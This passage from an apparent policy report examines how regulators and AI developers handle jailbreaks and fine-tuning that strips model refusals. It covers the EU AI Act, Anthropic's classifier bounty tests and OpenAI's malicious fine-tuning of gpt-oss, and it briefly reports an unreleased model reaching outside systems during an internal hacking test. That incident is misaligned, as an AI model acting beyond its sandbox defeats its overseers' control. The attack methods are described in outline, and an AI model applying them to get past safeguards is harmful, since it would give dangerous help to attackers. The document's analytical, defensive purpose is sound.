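The Act's existing test for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, does not use a compute threshold. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's intended purpose. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. The test is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose.

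The most detailed alternative comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposed measuring how much a model's behaviour had changed. In the version they preferred, evaluators score the original and the altered model in four areas of ability and add up the differences:

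d = Σ |Cᵢ(original) − Cᵢ(altered)|

If d exceeds a set limit, the altered model could count as new. The researchers chose this measure partly because it can add up successive changes, which would help with Orrick's question about repeated modifications. They left the choice of limit to policymakers.

This test would probably miss a fine-tuning attack too. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests has almost the same abilities as before, so d would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system's capabilities may stay the same while "its propensities (and hence risk) may have changed". Propensities are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the comparison but leave that for future work.

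They also describe a way to compare two models' answers question by question, with an adjustment for agreement by chance. A regulator could choose questions on a subject of particular concern, but general-knowledge questions would reveal little about refusals. The method was designed for multiple-choice tests, so a regulator would also need to adapt it to test whether a model complies with harmful requests.

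They also write that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so anyone who uses compute to predict a change in behaviour should consider the direction of the change. They do not apply this to safety training, but the fine-tuning studies suggest that it too is much easier to remove than to add. A single limit of a third of the original compute may be a reasonable way to identify models that have learned a lot, but it would be a poor way to identify those that have stopped refusing requests.

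In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold and adding a check for new or increased risks. According to Endal and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg would count jailbreaking a model by changing its parameters as a substantial modification, which would cover fine-tuning attacks directly. They also want developers to keep the original model, so that investigators can run the same tests on both versions and see whether a fault comes from the original or the customisation.

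When someone has removed a model's refusals, that comparison would correctly attribute the harmful answers to that change. It could also make the original developer look blameless, even if it knew how easily people could remove the refusals. Hacker and Holweg partly guard against this by making responsibility depend on what a company could foresee. Their risk check would cost small firms more than counting tokens does, although they propose simpler procedures for those firms.

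In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment to the Act that bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. As Mayer Brown summarises it, the ban also covers systems that a company places on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

A business that removed those measures from an image model and sold the result as an app could violate this ban, however little compute it used. But the ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model on its own is not a system, so the ban might not cover someone who published only the altered weights.

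### No acknowledgement of the fine-tuning findings

The guidelines do not mention jailbreaks, refusals or fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Only one of their fourteen footnotes cites a research paper, a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with more parameters, data and compute. The Commission cites it to support the formula for estimating compute, on which the limit is based.

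The AI Office went further in its April consultation paper, writing that it assumed "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk". Qi and colleagues had published their results eighteen months earlier. The assumption could still have been correct if no model available at the time would have added much danger even without its refusals, as NTIA had concluded about the models of 2024. But the AI Office gave no evidence for it and did not mention that people might remove safeguards. The final guidelines omit the sentence and state only that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion.

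The omission probably does not reflect ignorance, because the Code already named fine-tuning attacks when the guidelines appeared. The Commission may have expected the original developer's safeguards to deal with them. The Joint Research Centre's experts also advised on the guidelines, but the Centre did not release their studies until October (Joint Research Centre, 2025), so it is unclear whether officials had seen the remark about propensities when they settled the rule.

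The AI Office addressed modified models again in a list of questions and answers in 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility may depend on who controls the resulting system as well as on how much someone has changed it. That could eventually help regulators deal with a business that sells a model with its safeguards removed, but CADE's summary does not mention safeguards. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and experience require, and could, without amending the Act, add the deliberate removal of safeguards as an example of a significant change.

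## Anthropic's policy and the test for universal jailbreaks

The Commission's guidelines on modified models do not mention that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, has taken account of this since its first version in September 2023. But the company keeps its models' weights private, so it worries mostly about attackers who can only send prompts. The policy sets out which dangerous capabilities would require Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and what those safeguards must achieve.

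### From red-teaming to "robust"

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy on 19 September of that year. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, showing early signs of dangerous capabilities but posing no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

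In July, Anthropic had promised the White House that it would red-team its models. Under its new policy, higher levels might also require a "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks", which Anthropic contrasted with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The company also promised "maximum jailbreak response times" for ASL-3 models, and expert tests of every form of access, including fine-tuning.

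The policy also covered the danger that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, which most of the official texts overlooked. If Anthropic offered automated fine-tuning, it would filter customers' data and check that the resulting models had not lost their refusals. Qi and colleagues posted their fine-tuning results 16 days after the policy was released, so their published paper cannot be the source of these measures.

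In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced the standard that still shapes the company's approach. It redefined "ASL-3" from a kind of model to a set of safeguards, which had to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Of the seven criteria Anthropic listed, the one on red-teaming required that people with realistic resources be highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The policy thus took marginal risk into account, and the word "consistently" allowed for occasional failures.

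The criteria did not specify how many hours testers should spend or what counted as a pass. They also no longer set maximum response times, and instead required Anthropic to fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in danger.

A footnote said these tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if a developer released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation. It cited no study. Like the research, the footnote distinguished between the two kinds of access, but the point was common knowledge in the field by late 2024, so its source is unclear.

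Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the phrase "universal jailbreak" under the lower ASL-2 standard, for something Anthropic pays outsiders to report, but none of the seven criteria contains it. Universal jailbreaks became the main thing to prevent when Anthropic's researchers, and then the staff who applied the policy, had to decide what "robust" meant.

### 3,000 hours of attacks

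*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a jailbreak as universal if it reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed answers. The paper argues that a non-expert needs answers for most of the steps in a long project, so an attack that works on one question would not be enough. The answers also have to be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them.

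The defence uses separate language models, called classifiers, to screen prompts and answers. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model uses it to produce training examples, some disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier for answers updates its score with every fragment of text and can stop the model mid-reply. The paper cites Zou and colleagues' automated attack as one that this classifier mitigates. This citation is the clearest link between the 2023 studies and Anthropic's standard.

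Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers estimate, partly from participants' own reports, that these people spent more than 3,000 hours on it. To earn up to $15,000, participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader rated it as having at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safety training.

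None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five. They excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Such an error would be just as useful to a criminal, and Anthropic later said it counts such failures as real vulnerabilities.

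The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The paper's more practical figures come from a second system that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested this system with automated attacks.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of real traffic | Baseline | +0.38 percentage points |
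| Computing cost | Baseline | +23.7% |

The 0.38% increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The paper's abstract gives this figure close to the 3,000 hours of human attacks, and omits the 44% refusal rate of the system that was attacked. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the same system withstood the attacks and barely increased refusals for ordinary users.

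Sharma and colleagues also offer a simple model of why partial success might not help an attacker. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project has N steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all N is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The researchers call the model illustrative. It doesn't account for attackers who rephrase a question, look elsewhere for the missing answers, or need help with only one difficult step.

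### A public challenge and its winners

Then, from 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, each in the last two days of the test. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another borderline, because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question.

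People found a universal jailbreak within a week of the announcement. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because participants could see at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company did not fix the classifiers during the week. The effort involved is more informative than the success itself. All four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

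### Cheaper classifiers and better attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two ways around the earlier design, both of which exploited its separate checks of prompts and answers. The new "exchange" classifier evaluates each answer together with its prompt. To reduce computing costs, the researchers added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, this first check uses the model's internal activity.

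They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Prompts from testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
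| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. It needed about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier used, which is a large practical gain, but the evidence that it is also harder to break is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be more than a one-in-ten chance of seeing one or none.

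The counts of zero universal jailbreaks also depend on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority of target queries", yet they report that nobody found one because no attack answered all eight queries. By their definition, the single high-risk jailbreak of the production version was universal. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

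The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI tested versions of the classifiers. The paper acknowledges them but does not report their results. In separate tests in July 2026, FAR.AI used known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, whereas the UK institute's experts have broken every system they have tried.

### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

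Anthropic's accompanying *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets "robust" as putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. Of these routes, Anthropic was most worried about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find on the internet and use to get weeks or months of advice. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could require it to block unlikely routes as well or stop every attack. But it argued that its policy calls for proportionate measures, and that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits.

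Anthropic wrote that the large tests had used earlier classifiers, that the ones it was releasing were smaller and meant to refuse less, and that it could not guarantee the same robustness. It therefore ran new automated tests, in which the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of successful jailbreaks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This result is useful, but tests on old attacks can't show how a filter will perform against people who adapt to it.

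Anthropic came closer to measuring harm in a small trial that split 24 novices into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak for it. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups, whose scores did not differ significantly.

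Most of the 2023 studies lacked this comparison. It suggests that this jailbreak damaged the answers enough to make them useless. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group, which received an extra day. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same damage. In later work by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another lowered it only to 49%.

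### Why single answers were acceptable

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the new measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to protect commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. This follows from its view of the threat. If an amateur needs dozens of answers over several weeks, one leaked answer is little help, and a jailbreak that Anthropic repairs within days will stop working long before they finish.

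Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", or at most 73 days a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on how people would use those days. Someone who had to keep returning with new problems would have no such jailbreak on most days, but someone who could collect dozens of answers in one afternoon would need a jailbreak to work on only one day.

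Anthropic conceded that a person might quickly draw up a useful plan and then carry it out without the model. It said it could not be confident how likely that was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. The public challenge offers some support for the company's view. Even people who had solved seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, and they had an automated grader to guide them, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice.

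Anthropic's promises about repairs were looser than the argument requires. In one report, it aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak "within days to weeks". In the other, it wrote that adjustments often take one to ten days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix. It listed stronger responses, such as more powerful classifiers, as examples rather than commitments. Neither report sets the maximum time that the 2023 policy had promised.

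Anthropic tested whether it could repair its defences quickly. Its staff had a language model write variations on earlier jailbreaks and trained a new classifier on them, which took under an hour. The attack success rate on later attempts from the same programme fell from 11% to 0.53%. Wrongful refusals on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so each quick repair may deny some legitimate researchers access. To learn of new jailbreaks early, Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a report and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets.

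The reasoning about universal jailbreaks also affected the rules on theft. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic explained in the changelog that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic can repair a classifier after a jailbreak, and it could not recall stolen weights once a thief had published them.

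### One field and the model as a whole

A model that resists universal jailbreaks in biology may still be unsafe in other areas. The ASL-3 threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the classifiers Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. In the UK institute's tests across the industry, safeguards for other harmful requests failed far sooner than those for biological requests, as is to be expected when a company concentrates its defences in one area.

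Coverage within biology was also incomplete. The release candidate blocked 64.6% of the hazardous-knowledge questions by Li and colleagues that NTIA had cited, and 72.3% of the questions in a practical virology test. Anthropic said it did not want to block every question because both sets leave out the most dangerous material. It reported blocking every query from its own attack-planning trial.

Anthropic mostly made only the narrow claim. It was less careful in its February 2025 post, which said the classifiers "dramatically improved the robustness of the AI model against jailbreaking", based on tests about chemical weapons. Outsiders can be even less precise. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), a commentary from a US policy group, describes ASL-3 as a capability threshold that Claude Opus 4 triggered, although Anthropic had not decided whether the model reached it. ARI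 then asks why models "optimized for security" still behave inconsistently, and part of the answer is that Anthropic had optimised one layer of defence for one kind of request.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic released a third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

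Someone with access to the old classifiers could check the first promise by running the same attacks on the old and new versions. But the promise sets a low standard. The initial classifiers were probably similar to the previous generation in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, where people found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. If attackers improve, a system that is only as good as the original will protect less.

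Anthropic has also changed how it treats risks from competitors' models. In 2023 it wrote that another company's dangerous model would not justify Anthropic releasing one. This avoided the rising baseline in NTIA's test of marginal risk. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic may argue that it adds little to a danger that other developers already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

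Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stops, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. But a jailbreak standard that a company may set aside when its rivals are careless is weaker than the original promise to delay.

### Who judges the result

Anthropic wrote the standard, decided that "robust" chiefly meant resistant to universal jailbreaks, developed the defence, and ran most of the published tests. Its own models helped grade the answers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, then decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Casper and colleagues' complaint that companies control much of the evidence about their models applies fairly strongly here.

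Anthropic seems to have been open about its failures. It paid strangers to break its system, named the people who succeeded, and published figures that make its own claims look weaker. Its public record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes lapses it found in 2024, such as evaluations finished three days late and others that lacked basic elicitation techniques. The more serious problem is that Anthropic never set the pass mark in advance. When people broke the classifiers in February 2025, the policy didn't specify whether 50 hours of expert work was enough, and three months later the company concluded that its safeguards met the standard.

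Few outside checks have any power over a release. The government institutes can test the classifiers but cannot block a model. The 2026 policy provides for reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic, who receive the company's risk reports almost unredacted and publish their opinion. This review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. In a separate yearly review, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

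The EU's Code of Practice lets the AI Office question whether Anthropic's safeguards are "sufficiently robust". California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic addresses that law in separate compliance documents. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

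## OpenAI's framework and the fine-tuning test for open models

Anthropic's classifiers protect a model only while Anthropic runs it on its own computers. OpenAI gave up that kind of protection on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and compared the result with the limits in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy similar to Anthropic's.

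### From the 2023 framework to the 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated risk from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the ability of models to act on their own. OpenAI would run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards, and would deploy it only if its score with safeguards was "medium" or lower.

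OpenAI's framework called for tests to include versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, to approximate the "worst known case". OpenAI's stated reason was that fine-tuning may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It did not mention removing refusals, although Zhan and colleagues had by then told the company how they removed GPT-4's.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had no rule on publishing weights, and it listed refusals as a possible safeguard. A score that gave credit for refusals would have meant little for an open-weight model, because users could remove the refusals by fine-tuning it.

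In a March comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) wrote that developers who assess an open release should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The comment cited no attack study. OpenAI also acknowledged that anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards around a model. It suggested that society might have to prepare for the release of a future model that posed severe risks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

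OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, made the fine-tuning test company policy. Under it, evaluators should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and match their effort to the access attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Publishing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment.

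For closed models, this promise is narrower than OpenAI's 2023 plan to test fine-tuned versions whether or not it would publish the weights.

The new framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may deploy such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

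OpenAI's framework lists three ways to argue that safeguards against malicious users are sufficient: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring catches them in time, or only trusted people have access. The last two arguments fail once the weights are published, and the first fails if it depends on refusals, because fine-tuning can remove them. Of the safeguards OpenAI gives as examples, removing dangerous knowledge from the model is the most likely to still work after publication. A High rating should therefore usually stop OpenAI from publishing a model's weights, though the framework does not explicitly ban it.

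The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Its author considered biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, but a model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's decision rules give some support to the title's claim, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse their decisions.

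### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the test, criticizes how developers assessed earlier open models. According to the paper, the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would use an altered copy.

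Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The attackers simulated in 2023 spent a few hundred dollars at most.

The attack had two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. This stage only prepared the model for tests of what it could do, though a 2023 paper would have made the drop in refusals its main result.

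In the second stage, they trained one copy of the model on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests, with access to a browser and a terminal for running commands. They described the method only in outline and did not release the altered models.

The attack studies had an unusually direct influence on this test. Eric Wallace, lead author of the paper on the test, had co-written *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, the 2024 attack on GPT-4 that NIST cites. Daniel Kang, who worked with Zhan on the earlier GPT-4 study, was one of the outside reviewers. The paper also cites the work of Yang and colleagues on removing refusals with 100 examples, and the re-test of TAR by Qi, Wei and colleagues.

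OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with o3, a stronger closed model that it had already placed below High. For biology, it also compared the altered model with three open-weight models that it did not fine-tune: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### Biology: close to o3, with mixed results against experts

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, gives most of the comparisons with human experts.

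| Biology test | Human benchmark | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (higher expert benchmark) | Below both |
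| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored about zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. An evaluator who tested only the released version could have mistaken the refusals for a lack of knowledge.

In the paper, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, o3 scored higher on practical knowledge as well, but Wallace and colleagues had used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, and the altered model's average on them was similar to o3's. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

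That conclusion relies heavily on o3 being below the High threshold, and o3 was probably not far below it. OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier. The tests also measured the threshold only indirectly. The threshold concerns what novices could do with a model's help, but no novices took part, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Anthropic's trial with 24 novices was small, but it came closer to measuring that help.

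The two documents also differ on whether the release would make open models more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues wrote that it might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The model card states only that the release would not significantly advance the frontier, so a reader who checks only the card misses the possible small increase.

One exception to the reassuring comparison was a test on unpublished lab protocols, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three open rivals, even before malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had designed that test to cover practical knowledge that people can't find online, so it may measure added risk better than tests based on published material.

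OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training, but this precaution seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by filtering out the dangerous material, so OpenAI's result does not count against their approach.

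### Cybersecurity: little gained from fine-tuning

The hacking version scored slightly higher on professional-level contests, but the change was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

Removing refusals could not help here, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

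### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers called urgent. It added training data on errors in lab protocols, created the test with unpublished protocols, and reported failures caused by refusals separately from those caused by lack of ability.

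OpenAI did not adopt an urgent recommendation to have the model attempt each task several times in every evaluation and keep the best attempt. The company had tried this in part and expected little more from it. It also declined to drop the test on published protocols from its criteria, because no other test gave the same information.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI did not ask the reviewers whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and it limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, but it did not change its conclusions.

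OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight. One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria on when a model counts as High, and METR considered it only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal or explain them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered model was roughly as capable as o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

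### How long a worst-case estimate lasts

Although the paper's title refers to a worst case, OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Wallace and colleagues write that others might do better, because the team's training data were limited, its tools were simple, and further pre-training could restore dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. METR adds that the threat model did not cover a biology company that retrained the model extensively and then published the new version for others to use.

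The researchers have evidence that more effort would have added little at the time. The other methods they tried on the hacking tasks raised scores by at most four percentage points, and pooling many answers did not help on the one biology test where they tried it. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a browser. The estimate therefore depends less on the attacker's budget, but the findings also suggest that someone with far less money could get fairly close to the same result.

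Better tools may still appear after the release. OpenAI promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations, which may improve its next decision, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. New tools would also improve rival open models, so they might not increase the marginal risk of gpt-oss, but the total danger would still grow. A developer can allow for this by publishing only if the fine-tuned model falls well short of the limit, much as the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin. OpenAI has not published the size of its margin.

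The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as NTIA's test, because each release raises the baseline for the next. SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the best open model, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. Before OpenAI had finished the study, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out and raised the baseline, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would not advance the frontier much.

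Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any obvious jump, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's biology threshold helps because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that later releases cannot change. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

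OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison probably exaggerated the risk that gpt-oss added. The choice was cautious, but it meant that OpenAI didn't measure how dangerous the existing open models could be after fine-tuning.

The test has a narrower purpose than safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. If a model could not cause a catastrophe even without its refusals, losing them this way would not make it catastrophic. But the test does not cover harms below OpenAI's threshold, such as fraud or harassment, so anyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss still needs to check whether the model refuses what it should.

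### OpenAI's new rules in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

By August OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, still using the Preparedness Framework's definition of that level. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had found that every model they evaluated was well below the High level for cybersecurity, so their results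 on hacking can't be assumed to hold for current models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers write a structured safety argument before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for these practices.

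In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the controls then in place. During research, the company kept its models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). When its own staff started using a model, the company tested whether the model behaved as intended and monitored it closely.

These changes mainly address models that behave dangerously inside the company. For released models, OpenAI describes blocking and monitoring, but these cannot replace a fine-tuning test for an open-weight model.

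### The test and other developers

Wallace and colleagues offered their method as guidance for other companies that publish weights. Meta and Google are obvious candidates, since the paper criticises how they assessed Llama 3 and Gemma. Meta had already influenced another part of OpenAI's policy. A footnote in the 2025 framework credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with helping to shape the criteria for which dangers to track, such as whether a harm is new and whether it can be reversed.

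The EU Code's rules on elicitation come closest to requiring developers in general to run this kind of fine-tuning test, but they do not bind Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek and Alibaba developed two of the three open models in OpenAI's comparison.

Anyone with enough skill and computing power could run the test on those models, since their weights are public. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do so for every model it compared. A smaller developer would find the whole procedure even harder to copy, but it could carry out the first stage by removing the refusals and repeating its capability tests. That stage accounted for much of the gain in biology.

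## US government jailbreak tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, released the results of its attacks on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced in June that he would reform the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI (NIST, 2025). Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

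NIST has since renamed the unit again. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes looking for security vulnerabilities that arise from using "adversaries'" systems. The unit also tests American models, under voluntary agreements with their developers, and is supposed to help ensure US dominance of international standards. Because it has to promote one side of the comparison, its choice of models and settings deserves a close look, though its measurements may still be fair.

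### DeepSeek: 94% against 8%

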